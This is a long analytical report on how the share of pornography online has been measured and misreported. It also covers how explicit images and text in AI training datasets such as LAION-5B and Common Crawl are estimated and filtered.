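Hoffman and Novak (1995), two professors at Vanderbilt University, attacked both Rimm's study and Time's coverage of it in *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*. They objected that a study of selected adult bulletin boards could not support conclusions about online life in general. They also pointed out that Rimm had counted what people posted to Usenet, which is no evidence of how much people traded explicit pictures.

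Readers could have worked out a much smaller number from Time's own story. Time's *Online Erotica* put pornographic image files at about 3% of Usenet messages and Usenet at 11.5% of internet traffic. Three per cent of 11.5% is about 0.35%, which is consistent with Hoffman and Novak's estimate, as EFF reported it, of less than half of 1% of all traffic.

That estimate was too low. The 3% is a share of messages and the 11.5% is a share of data, so multiplying them doesn't give a share of either, and pictures take up far more data than text. Wordyard (1995) reported the critics' arithmetic but found Rimm's reasoning about file sizes persuasive. By Rimm's count, the same newsgroups carried 22% of Usenet's data, which would be 2.5% of internet traffic, about seven times the critics' figure. The 2.5% is also flawed because it includes everything else posted in those groups and leaves out the young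 World Wide Web.

### Random samples of servers and pages

Estimating what share of the web was pornographic required a sample chosen without regard to content. Lawrence and Giles (1999), in *Accessibility of Information On the Web*, drew one by picking internet addresses at random. They tried 3.6 million addresses and found a web server, a computer that delivers web pages, at one in 269. Many of these servers were printers or routers, or hosted placeholder pages. They removed these by hand, along with servers that required a password, and estimated that the public web ran on 2.8 million servers.

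They then classified 2,500 of the servers by hand. About 83% had commercial content, 6% belonged to universities, colleges or research labs, and about 1.5% had pornography. Given sampling error alone, the true figure for pornography could be anywhere between 1% and 2%. Leaving out password-protected servers probably lowered the estimate a little, because some pornography was for subscribers only. The estimate is also a share of servers, not pages, and a single server could hold one page or millions.

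Philip Stark, the statistician whose court evidence on searches appeared in the last section, also studied web pages. For *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, he took random samples from the indexes of two search engines, MSN in 2005 and Google in 2006. A team opened the pages and sorted them into categories. Adult entertainment made up 1.1% of the 36,557 working pages from MSN and 1.1% of the 10,009 from Google.

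A broader definition would not have raised the figure much. Of the pages the team viewed, including search results, 1,382 were adult entertainment and 890 contained other sexual references or nudity, such as genitalia in an artistic or educational context. If the indexes had the same mix, counting both kinds would raise the share from 1.1% to about 1.8%.

A search index doesn't cover the whole web, though. Lawrence and Giles had found that search engines were much less likely to include sites with few links leading to them, so Stark's samples could have missed obscure pornographic sites. But they got a similar result by sampling random addresses, which doesn't depend on links.

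The low figure is also more credible because Stark's employer, the Justice Department, had strong reason to want a large one. Ackerman reports in *Study finds Web isn't teeming with sex* that the American Civil Liberties Union, the department's opponent in the case, said the analysis did not appear to help the government much.

The same project also produced figures that could have made a far more alarming headline. Of the pages returned for the most popular searches, 14.1% were adult, and 37.1% of those searches returned at least one adult page. The second figure is almost identical to the most famous claim about the share of web pages that are adult, which came out four years later.

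### Optenet's 37% of web pages

Optenet (2010), a company that sold internet filters, announced that pornography made up 37% of all web pages. It based this figure on about 4 million addresses from the database it maintained for its customers' security systems.

The company had published much the same figure before. Wilson's *Separate reports both say lurid material no longer rules Web traffic trends* puts pornography at 36% of the web in 2007, based on a study of "the full Internet" that covered 155 million pages. Youth Today's *2008 International Internet Trends Study* (2008) gives 35%, based on more than 3 million addresses. Other details match so closely that the two reports almost certainly describe the same study. For example, one gives 469% and the other 470% for the growth in sites promoting anorexia and bulimia. Even 155 million pages fell far short of the full internet, which Lawrence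 and Giles had estimated at 800 million pages eight years earlier.

The more serious problem is how pages got into the database. A filter company needs to catalogue as many pornographic pages as it can, because its customers pay it to block them, but it has much less reason to catalogue other pages. If 11 of every 1,000 web pages are pornographic, as Stark's rate implies, a database containing all 11 and only 19 of the other 989 would be 37% pornographic. Optenet called its sample representative, and it may well have been representative of the database, but that would not make it representative of the web.

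Optenet also announced that adult and illegal content had grown by 17% in a year. In *Silliest Statistic of the Week*, Calamia (2010) repeated an objection from the blog Geeks Are Sexy that growth in the number of such pages means little if the whole web is growing too. If the rest of the web had grown by 30%, pornography's share would have fallen.

Optenet had used "total content" and "web pages" interchangeably. NIC.UA's *Pornography accounts for 37% of total internet traffic* then turned the figure into a claim about what people download. The figure doesn't measure demand, because it came from a blocking list and counted pages, not visits.

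### The claim that pornography is 30% of traffic

In 2012 Sebastian Anthony of the technology site ExtremeTech obtained internal figures from YouPorn, then the second-largest pornography site. *The Real Mainstream Media* (Walker, 2012) quotes the argument he based on them. At its busiest, YouPorn served 4,000 pages a second, which Anthony equated to 800 gigabits of data a second. He put traffic across the whole internet at about half an exabyte a day, or roughly 50,000 gigabits a second, so YouPorn accounted for "almost 2%" of it. He reasoned that there were dozens of sites on YouPorn's scale and concluded that it was "probably not unrealistic" to put pornography at 30% of all data transferred.

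The second step divides one site's peak traffic by the whole internet's average. Anthony also had YouPorn's average, which Gizmodo's *How Much Porn Does the Internet Hold?* quotes as 950 terabytes a day. Dividing that by the internet's half an exabyte (500,000 terabytes) a day gives YouPorn a share of about 0.2%, roughly an eighth of the figure he used.

Even as a peak, 800 gigabits per second looks too high. YouPorn served about 100 million pages a day, so 950 terabytes a day is 9.5 megabytes a page. At that size, 4,000 pages a second would need about 300 gigabits per second.

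The correction also undermines the third step. YouPorn's share was 0.19%, so it would take about 158 sites of its size to reach 30% of traffic. Two dozen would account for 4.6%, which is a generous estimate because only one site was bigger than YouPorn. Thousands of small sites would add something, but YouPorn's own numbers make a single-digit share much more plausible than 30%.

The Next Web's *World's second largest porn site bares its titillating facts and figures* (2012) kept the qualifier "at peak" when it repeated the 2% figure. Other outlets were less careful with the 30% figure. Internet Monitor's *Is the Internet for Porn?* (2013), a post on a Harvard University blog, raised it to "at least one third" while linking to the ExtremeTech article. The Week's *Stats of our lives* stated 30% without qualification and cited "Daily News" as its source.

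### Claims about visitors and searches

Another popular claim is that pornography sites get more visitors each month than Netflix, Amazon and Twitter combined. It comes from an infographic by Paint Bottle, a new adult video site, which the Huffington Post published in 2013. Gutelle (2013), in *Porn Sites Scoring Over 450 Million Uniques A Month*, noted that the infographic's figure of 450 million unique visitors was already almost two years out of date.

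Analytics companies usually identify "unique visitors" by browser or internet address. Gutelle cites a reader's comment that many people hide their address when they look at pornography, so one person can count as several. If the original source added up the visitors to each site, someone who used three sites on both a phone and a laptop could count six times. The claim also compares a whole category of sites with three companies.

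The claim could still be true, since Wright and colleagues' later ranking compared sites one by one and did not test the combined total. Either way, the claim doesn't give a share of any total. YouTube alone announced more than a billion monthly visitors around the time the infographic appeared.

An older figure, that a quarter of all searches are for pornography, at least has a clear denominator. ClickZ's *Porn Pages Reach 260 Million* printed it alongside statistics from Internet Filter Review, whose name suggests an interest in selling filters, and gave the number of such searches as 68 million a day. The article also includes traffic data from August 2003. In the logs that Spink's group had coded two years earlier, between 3.5% and 10.8% of searches were sexual, so a quarter was probably at least twice the true share.

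A still higher figure for searches was accurate as first stated. Professor Thimbleby told The Independent that, by his own subjective estimate, 47% of the 11,000 most-repeated searches on one search engine were pornographic. Sexual terms are heavily over-represented among the most-repeated searches, so dropping the words "most-repeated" would turn his finding into a greatly exaggerated claim about searches in general.

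### Corrections that needed correcting

People trying to debunk these figures have made similar mistakes. The blogger behind Ministry of Truth rejected comparisons based on data volume because video uses so much data. He estimated that a five-minute YouTube clip was as large as 20,500 tweets. He instead used traffic estimates from the company Alexa and found that pornography sites received 2.4% of visits and 1.8% of page views among 99 of the 100 biggest sites. After sampling the next 400, he concluded that adult sites made up no more than 2–3% of internet traffic.

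The blog's own figures don't support "no more than", because the top 500 sites received about 48% of all page views and the blogger never examined the other sites. The estimate may be somewhat low, since The Next Web's *Who are the biggest consumers of online porn?* (2015), written with the analytics firm Similarweb, gives 4.41% of desktop visits.

A share of visits also can't refute a claim about data. Phillips (2015), in *X-rated talent*, compared the 2–3% of visits with ExtremeTech's 30% of data and called it an order of magnitude lower, but the two figures could both be true. In the invented population at the start of this report, adult sites got 5% of the visits and 34% of the data. The 30% figure fails because the arithmetic behind it is flawed.

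In an article complaining about "crazy statistics", Vice stated that pornography was about 4% of web traffic. The figure came from Ogas and Gaddam's count of pornographic sites among the million most visited, which doesn't measure traffic. The article also quotes Ogas giving Stark's result as 1.5%, but Stark found 1.1% for indexed pages and 1.7% for search results. An AP line quoted in beSpacific's *DOJ Releases Expert's Report On Google Child Online Protection Act Case* (2006) had already misreported Stark's 1% of pages as 1% of "Web sites".

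FunFactz's *The 80% Myth* disputes the claim that 80% of all pictures on the internet show naked women, and reasonably suggests that it grew out of Rimm's 83.5%. It gives the real share of images as 20%, credited only to "researchers". For websites, it cites an unnamed 2024 study that found 0.64% of .com domains were adult. Either number might be right, but readers can't check them.

### How often the figures were wrong

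| Figure | Source | True denominator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.5% of images | Rimm, 1995 | Image posts in 32 Usenet newsgroups | Says nothing about the internet as a whole |
| Under 0.5% of traffic | Hoffman and Novak, 1995 | None: a share of messages times a share of data | Too low |
| 1.5% of servers | Lawrence and Giles, 1999 | Public web servers | Sound for its date |
| A quarter of searches | ClickZ, about 2003 | Searches, by an unknown method | Probably at least twice too high |
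| 1.1% of pages | Stark, 2006 | Pages in two search indexes | Sound for its date |
| 37% of pages | Optenet, 2010 | Addresses in a filter company's database | Far too high for the web |
| 30% of traffic | ExtremeTech, 2012 | One site's peak over the internet's average, scaled up | Unsupported and probably several times too high |
| More visitors than Netflix, Amazon and Twitter | Paint Bottle, 2013 | "Unique visitors", with no total | Possibly true, but not a share |
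| 4% of traffic | Vice | The million most visited sites | Wrong denominator |
| 2–3% of traffic | Ministry of Truth | Visits and page views, mostly at the biggest sites | Plausible, perhaps low |
| 20% of images | FunFactz | Unknown | No source |

Of the five striking claims here that people often repeat, four (the 83.5%, the quarter of searches, the 37% and the 30%) are far too high, or probably too high, as statements about the internet, the web or searching in general. Nobody can check the other, the Netflix comparison, without knowing how its source counted visitors. These five aren't a random sample of claims about pornography, because they became famous partly for being surprising, and surprising numbers are more likely to be mistakes.

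The errors have different causes. Rimm's and Optenet's figures came from collections that were already rich in pornography, and people who repeated them then changed the denominators. Anthony extrapolated from a single site. Repetition also added errors, as when The Week credited the 30% figure to a newspaper that did not originate it.

At least two of the five figures came from companies with a commercial interest in a big number, and the claim that a quarter of searches are for pornography probably did too. A high figure helped Optenet, which wanted parents to worry about pornography, and Paint Bottle, which wanted people to watch it.

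## Explicit images in scraped image-text datasets

Outsiders could not inspect the data behind most of the figures in the last section, but some image-text datasets, the collections of captioned pictures that developers use to train image generators, are public. Published estimates of the share of explicit images in these datasets range from under 1% to about 3%. Most of these estimates come from automatic classifiers, which can flag more harmless pictures than explicit ones.

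### Building a dataset from links

The largest public examples come from the nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network). *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion image links, each paired with a text. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

The image links come from the page code in Common Crawl's archive. Many have alt text, a description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. LAION's volunteers extracted the links that had alt text, downloaded the pictures, and discarded very small files and texts of fewer than five characters.

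LAION then used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to check whether each picture matched its text. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it gives a picture and a fitting caption similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. LAION kept English pairs scoring at least 0.28 and other pairs scoring at least 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates. A later section covers its biases.

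The share of explicit images in these datasets is therefore a share of image-text pairs. A picture counts only if somebody wrote text for it, and it can count again at every web address where it appears. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate by Webster and colleagues that LAION-5B has 700 million duplicate images, or about 12% of the total. If websites copy pornography more than other pictures, its share of pairs will be higher than its share of distinct pictures.

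### ImageNet

The first of these audits, Prabhu and Birhane's *Large Datasets* (2020), examined the most widely used part of ImageNet, about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. ImageNet, which helped start the current wave of AI research, sorts pictures under nouns, and paid workers checked that the pictures matched. Prabhu and Birhane ran an NSFW classifier on the pictures and averaged the scores for each class. They used those averages, along with estimates of the age and gender of the people pictured, to decide where to look by hand.

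A manual search confirmed 62 pictures, about 0.005% of the total, that were pornographic, showed someone's private parts, or were voyeuristic shots taken up skirts or on beaches. This count is a minimum because the search covered only where software indicated, although other studies would not count some of the beach photographs as explicit.

The classifier's results were very different. Five classes stood out: bikinis, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, miniskirts and bras. Their average scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 out of 1, and most of the people pictured were women. If these classes were of average size, they held about 6,000 pictures in total, and the 62 confirmed pictures were about 1% of them. The scores were probably high because of the swimwear and underwear.

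Prabhu and Birhane also found slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a set of 79 million small pictures. Its creators withdrew it after the press reported the finding.

### LAION-400M

In August 2021, LAION released its first large dataset, LAION-400M, which has 413 million English image-text pairs. In *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, Schuhmann (2021) put the explicit share at less than 1% and concluded that this was too low to be a problem.

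The team based the claim on 3,456 pairs that it labelled by hand, of which 12 (0.35%) were explicit. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 0.2% and 0.6%, so "less than 1%" was correct. But 0.35% of 413 million is about 1.4 million explicit pictures.

The same sample shows how badly an automatic tagger can do on ordinary web pictures. LAION's software compared each picture's embedding with the embeddings of category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". It tagged a picture "NSFW" if the two closest words were both sexual, and "UNSURE" if only one was. In the sample, it flagged 73 harmless pictures and only 4 of the 12 explicit ones. Anyone relying on the tags would have put the explicit share at 2.2%, more than six times the share found by hand.

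A month later, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, entered neutral words into the search page LAION provided for the dataset. "Big", "small", "Asian", "aunty", "mummy" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned pornographic pictures. Some searches also returned scenes of rape.

A search page shows the closest matches first, so a few dozen explicit pictures among hundreds of millions can fill the screen. Birhane and colleagues recognised that the search software might be responsible for the explicit results, so they also counted captions. They took every image-text pair whose caption contained "desi" (a word for people from the Indian subcontinent), "nun" or "Latina", and checked whether the caption or the link contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common swear word.

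The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, includes only pairs that contained one of the seven terms and that LAION's software had also tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE".

| Word in caption | Pairs | Contain a listed term | Contain a listed term and are tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 7.1% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 17.6% |

The larger percentages are probably too high. "Adult" would catch a nun costume in adult sizes, and if the search matched parts of words, "hot" would also have caught "photo" and "hotel". Birhane and colleagues say the task needs better tools than word matching. The stricter percentages could be too high or too low, because the tagger made many mistakes in the hand-labelled sample. But even 6.8% is about twenty times the dataset's average.

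### Why a low average hides high rates

These rates are compatible with an average of 0.35% because the words are rare. The three words together appear in at most 89,000 pairs, or 0.02% of the dataset. If every pair with a listed term were explicit, these pairs would still add only 0.006 percentage points to the average.

The explicit share for a word depends on how much more common the word is in explicit captions than in captions generally:

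share for the word = overall share × (frequency in explicit captions ÷ frequency in all captions)

"Latina" appears in about one caption in 11,000. If the stricter count is right, it appears in about one explicit caption in 216, which makes it roughly 50 times as common in explicit captions as in captions overall. Multiplying 0.35% by 50 gives the 17.6% in the table, allowing for rounding. A word like "woman" could be just as common in explicit captions, but a much smaller share of the captions containing it would be explicit, because it also appears constantly in captions from stock photography and clothing shops.

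Many of the words that returned pornography name women, probably because of how people caption pictures. Pornography sites label pictures by the type of woman in them, such as her ethnicity, family role or job, so that people searching for that type will find them. They seem to label men much less. Other publishers have little reason to use the same labels. A newspaper captions a photograph of a Latina politician with her name, and a family that posts a picture of an aunt may not write any alt text. Pornography sites therefore supply an unusually large share of the captions that contain some of these words.

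This doesn't explain every result, since "big" and "small" don't refer to people. Birhane and colleagues counted captions for only three words, so their figures don't measure how much lower the rates are for words that refer to men.

The figure for "Latina" mostly reflects who uses the word in captions. A naive learner would mistake it for a measure of how often people want pornography when they think of Latinas.

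### The tags on LAION-5B

For LAION-5B, LAION replaced the tagger with a trained classifier that scores each picture from 0 to 1. The dataset's announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), counted a picture as unsafe if it scored above 0.5. By that measure, 2.9% of the 2.3 billion English pairs were explicit, as were 3.3% of the pairs in other languages and 3% of the pairs whose language the software could not identify, many of which have only a product or place name as text. Together these contain about 180 million explicit pictures.

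The three shares are too similar to show much about differences between languages, because slightly different error rates in each group could produce the gaps. They are also eight to ten times the share found by hand count in LAION-400M, although both datasets were built from Common Crawl in much the same way.

Part of that difference may come from how NSFW was defined. Schuhmann and colleagues gathered training pictures in five categories: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (pornographic cartoons in a Japanese style) and "sexy". They counted the last three as NSFW, so the classifier may have learned to flag pictures that are suggestive but not explicit. Classifier error could account for much of the rest. They found the training pictures by searching LAION-400M for words related to each category. People had not checked all of the training data, according to *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, the software's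 own page.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If the classifier's error rates are known, the true share can be worked out from the flagged share. The classifier flags some explicit pictures correctly and some safe pictures by mistake:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

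Schuhmann and colleagues tested a classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of five categories. It caught 96.45% of the explicit pictures and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. At those rates, if it scanned 100,000 web pictures, of which 3,000 were explicit, it would catch 2,894 explicit pictures and wrongly flag 7,721 safe ones. It would flag 10.6% of all the pictures, and only about 27% of those flagged would be explicit.

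With these error rates, the correction is:

true share = (flagged share − 0.0796) / 0.8849

For a flagged share of 10.6%, this gives the expected 3%. For the 3% that LAION reported, it gives −5.6%, which is impossible. A classifier that wrongly flags 7.96% of safe pictures would flag 7.96% of a dataset with no explicit pictures. Any lower flagged share means the test error rates don't apply to that dataset.

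One reason is that the two figures come from different classifiers. The 96.45% and 7.96% are from an early version built on EfficientNetV2, an image-recognition network. LAION then switched to a classifier that uses CLIP embeddings and used it to produce the published shares.

For the CLIP-based classifier, Beaumont gives only an overall accuracy of 96.1%, on a balanced test set of 3,000 pictures. If "balanced" means half explicit and half safe, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate must be 0.922, however the mistakes were divided. A flagged share of 3% then gives these results:

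| False-alarm rate | True share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 0% |
| 3.9% (mistakes divided equally) | −1.0% |

Changing the false-alarm rate by one percentage point changes the estimated share of explicit images by more than one point, which is a lot when the true share may be about 1%. If the classifier made both kinds of mistake equally often in the test, the estimated share is again negative, which is impossible. Even the right classifier's test results may therefore not carry over to the web.

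The likely reason is that false alarms depend heavily on what the safe pictures show. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran LAION's CLIP-based classifier on safe pictures with a stricter cut-off of 0.7. It wrongly flagged one of 11,685 pictures with no people in them and 7.5% of web photographs of people. The rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for photographs of women than for photographs of men. If the two figures cover the same pictures, the classifier flagged about 19% of the photographs of women and 1% of those of men. Most of the women were doing ordinary things like playing sports, eating or posing for the camera.

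A web dataset has many pictures of products, buildings and landscapes, so its false-alarm rate should fall somewhere between those extremes. Prabhu and Birhane quote an estimate that 23% of the pictures in Tiny Images show people. If the same were true of LAION-5B, the false-alarm rate would be roughly 1.7% and the true explicit share roughly 1.4%. That share would be an overestimate if LAION-5B has a larger share of pictures of people, as it may, or if the lower cut-off that LAION used produced more false alarms, as it would be expected to.

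The share of explicit images could be as low as 0.3%, based on the hand count for LAION-400M, or as high as just over 3%, based on the tags on LAION-5B. A larger hand count would narrow this range. To measure a share of 0.35% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 54,000 randomly chosen images.

### Known abuse material and Re-LAION-5B

Researchers use different methods to look for explicit pictures that are illegal. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Without viewing the material, his team compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with child protection organisations' databases of known material. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported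 matches to the American clearing house for such cases, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed them where it could.

Thiel identified 1,008 links, or about one in 5.8 million, according to LAION (2024). LAION had tried to filter out illegal content before publishing the dataset. It withdrew its datasets in December 2023 and told Fortune (2023) that it would make sure they were safe before republishing them. But people had already downloaded copies and trained models on them, and removing a link from a list does not remove the picture from the web.

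In August 2024 LAION checked the original dataset against fingerprints from child protection organisations and from Thiel, removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B. LAION calls the number an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer worked, but the bound applies only to material those organisations already knew about, since a fingerprint can't match a picture that nobody has reported.

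The two versions of Re-LAION-5B show how much the cut-off matters. The stricter version leaves out every picture that scored above 0.45, which was 3.04% of the original. Beaumont found almost the same share with a cut-off of 0.5, so few pictures can have scored between 0.45 and 0.5. The other version leaves out only pictures that scored above 0.95 and whose text also contained suspicious keywords. These made up 1.12% of the original, or 65 million pictures. If most of them were explicit, the true share was at least about 1%, which would rule out the lower part of the tenfold range. LAION did not publish a hand count that would confirm that most were explicit.

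The change in the dataset's size is not a good measure of how much of it is explicit. Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion image-text pairs, about 5.5% fewer than LAION-5B, and neither filter accounts for a drop that large.

### Audits since 2025

Recent audits have mostly examined other aspects of these datasets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that overlaps with it substantially and also came from Common Crawl. It describes a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the software LAION used to select attractive pictures. It notes that developers have become reluctant to reveal what they train on, so it is hard to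 tell how many image generators still use LAION's data.

The best recent evidence about explicit pictures comes from *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a new dataset from a pool of 121.1 million pictures from LAION and other sources. The team first removed 1.29 million LAION pictures that were missing from the stricter version of Re-LAION. They then ran three NSFW classifiers on the rest and removed the 1.19 million pictures, about 1%, that at least one classifier flagged.

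That 1% doesn't show that Re-LAION missed a similar share of explicit pictures. The pool also included Flickr photographs and AI-generated pictures, and the team had already excluded small or unattractive pictures from the two largest sources. The team also removed a picture if any of three classifiers flagged it, so the classifiers' false alarms added up. If each classifier wrongly flagged a different third of 1% of the safe pictures, false alarms alone would account for the 1%.

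Aubin and colleagues accepted those false alarms in order to miss fewer explicit pictures. As a final check, they inspected the 100 pictures in the filtered pool that most resembled a few known explicit ones, and found nothing harmful. This result supports the claim that the filters worked more strongly than the claim that 1% of the pictures had been explicit.

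## Sexual content in text used to train language models

Explicit text is harder to count than explicit pictures, because the same words turn up in pornography, medical advice, court rulings and novels. Two large audits suggest that roughly 1–2% of English pages in Common Crawl are explicit. The share is usually lower in the filtered collections that developers train on, but in some languages it is far higher.

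### Four ways to find sexual text

The simplest way to find sexual pages is to search for words on a list. To build C4, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, Google discarded every page that contained a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Treating every discarded page as sexual would therefore overstate the number of sexual pages about threefold. In a hand check, 22% of the discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless.

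Word lists also miss sexual text that avoids explicit words. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026), a study of Spanish-language song lyrics, gives the example of a singer who claims to know a lover's poses. Word lists would also miss erotic fiction that relies on euphemism. Conversely, a filter that counts listed words may wrongly flag a long novel with one sex scene, which may contain more of them than a short pornographic page. Limiting the proportion of listed words, rather than their number, makes this error less likely.

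Another method is to check whether a page's website is on a list of adult sites. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) describes how earlier researchers compiled such a list by searching web addresses for words like "porn" and "sex", copying entries from pornography directories, and adding sites that the traffic company Alexa had labelled adult. This method doesn't flag a hospital's advice on sexual health but, as in the traffic studies, it misses explicit material on general sites, including fiction sites. It also misses spam inserted into other people's pages. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a Chinese news page with ordinary text in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, including one phrase repeated 67 times.

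Trained classifiers use the whole text. One from the chip company Nvidia assigns each page to one of 27 subjects, including "Adult", "Health" and "Books and Literature". It can therefore label a medical page "Health" rather than "Adult", but it may also label an explicit novel "Books and Literature". *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that the classifier chose the right subject for 77.9% of 500 hand-labelled pages, compared with 77.5% for Google's commercial service, which supplied most of the Nvidia classifier's training labels. Neither figure measures how well the software recognises adult pages in particular.

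A language model can also classify pages by following written instructions. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". The paper counts pornography and sexual exploitation as toxic, and clinical advice, relationship education and artistic nudity as topical. Erotic fiction doesn't clearly belong in either category. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 87% of the sexually toxic ones, and it was right about 89% of the pages it flagged as sexually toxic.

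Those results depend heavily on the model. Across all kinds of harm, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and its smaller Gemma 2 found 23%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the instructions for GPT-4o.

Judging every page is also expensive. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, estimate that classifying 26.5 million pages with a large model would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, even if the model read only the first 400 characters of each. Researchers therefore have the large model judge a sample, or train a small classifier to imitate its judgments. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used the second approach to sort a 200-billion-token corpus by topic. The small classifier is cheap to run, but it learns the large model's mistakes.

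### English web text

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's late 2020 release for words and phrases taken from adult websites. They found at least one on 2.36% of pages, at least three on 1.36%, and at least ten on 0.73%. They did not check by hand how many of those pages were explicit. A single listed word could easily appear in a news story or a health leaflet, so 1.36% is probably a better estimate of the share of explicit pages than 2.36%.

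When the pages were ranked by how closely their writing resembled Wikipedia, the bottom third contained about three quarters of the pages with three or more listed words, and nine tenths of those with ten or more. Much of the vocabulary was therefore on pages of keywords and fragments rather than in ordinary prose.

Mendu and colleagues judged 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. They classed these shares of pages as sexual:

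| Corpus | Toxic | Topical | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

FineWeb has almost as many pages about sex as Common Crawl, but fewer than half as many toxic ones. Methods that can't distinguish the two kinds, including many word lists, would show little difference between the corpora.

The last section's correction for classifier error also applies here. GPT-4o flagged only 0.5% of C4 as sexually toxic, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 0.5%. If its false-alarm rate on Common Crawl was also between zero and 0.5%, and it found 87% of sexually toxic pages, the true share of such pages in Common Crawl was between 2.0% and 2.5%. The 87% is uncertain because the test set had only 41 sexually toxic pages.

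Not all of those pages are pornography. Mendu and colleagues put explicit pornography at 78% of Common Crawl's toxic content. They must mean 78% of its sexual content, because only about half of the toxic pages were sexual. That would make pornography about 1.7% of Common Crawl's pages, close to the 1.36% from the word list. In C4 and FineWeb, about half of the sexually toxic pages had milder content, such as racy descriptions of people, so pornography would be at most about 0.2% of C4 and 0.4% of FineWeb.

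There is no comparable figure for the Pile, a widely used collection that mixes web pages with books, computer code, court opinions and scientific papers. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced it, used a profanity checker and reports a smaller share of profane words in the whole collection than in its web pages alone. The check covered only English sentences because the software treats the German word "die", meaning "the", as profane. Profanity is also not a reliable sign of sexual content, since an angry forum post can be full of swearing and erotica may contain none.

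*Zyda* (2024) allows a rough estimate. It describes a training dataset built partly from a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. Two rules based on a list of sexual words removed 262,013 documents, about 0.1% of the 211 million that *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) gives for the full collection. If all the removed documents were web pages, they would be about 0.5% of the collection's 55 million web pages.

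Counting documents also gives books very little weight. The Pile's largest book collection makes up 0.09% of its documents but 12% of its data, and the average book in that collection is as long as about 120 of the Pile's web pages. A few thousand explicit novels would barely change the share of documents that are explicit, but they would contain a lot of sexual text.

### Other languages

The highest published rates come from *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), for which 51 volunteers checked web datasets by hand. They read about 100 sentences per language and marked the pornographic ones. In CCAligned, a set of sentences paired with their translations for training translation software, the average rate across the 65 languages checked was 5.3%. When each language was weighted by its amount of data, the average was 2.9%.

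Kreutzer and colleagues write that the share was above 10% for 11 languages, although their full results show only nine. Oromo, spoken mainly in Ethiopia and Kenya, had the highest share, at 24%, but the sample was so small that the true share could be from about 17% to 33%. Wolof had 18%, and Nepali and Latvian had 14% each.

Much of this text is probably labeled with the wrong language. Suppose a crawl has 2 billion pages, and the software that identifies languages wrongly labels one page in 100,000 as Oromo. If the crawl has only 5,000 real Oromo pages, the 20,000 false ones will outnumber them, and four fifths of the pages labeled Oromo won't be Oromo. The same number of errors would be negligible for German, which has many millions of pages. Mistakes are also more likely on text that barely resembles any language, such as the strings of keywords common in pornographic spam.

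The Wolof results support this explanation. In 98% of the Wolof sentence pairs, at least one side was in the wrong language or wasn't really language. Those pairs must include at least nine tenths of the pornographic ones. The 18% figure for pornography is therefore almost no evidence of what Wolof speakers write or read.

CCAligned's design may have made the problem worse. Its method matches pages whose addresses differ only in a language code, which favours sites that publish the same page in many languages. Some of these are likely to be pornography sites that use automatic translation. In a language with few other translated pages, a handful of such sites could supply much of the text. Developers are also less likely to notice the problem there, because they mostly test their datasets in widely used languages.

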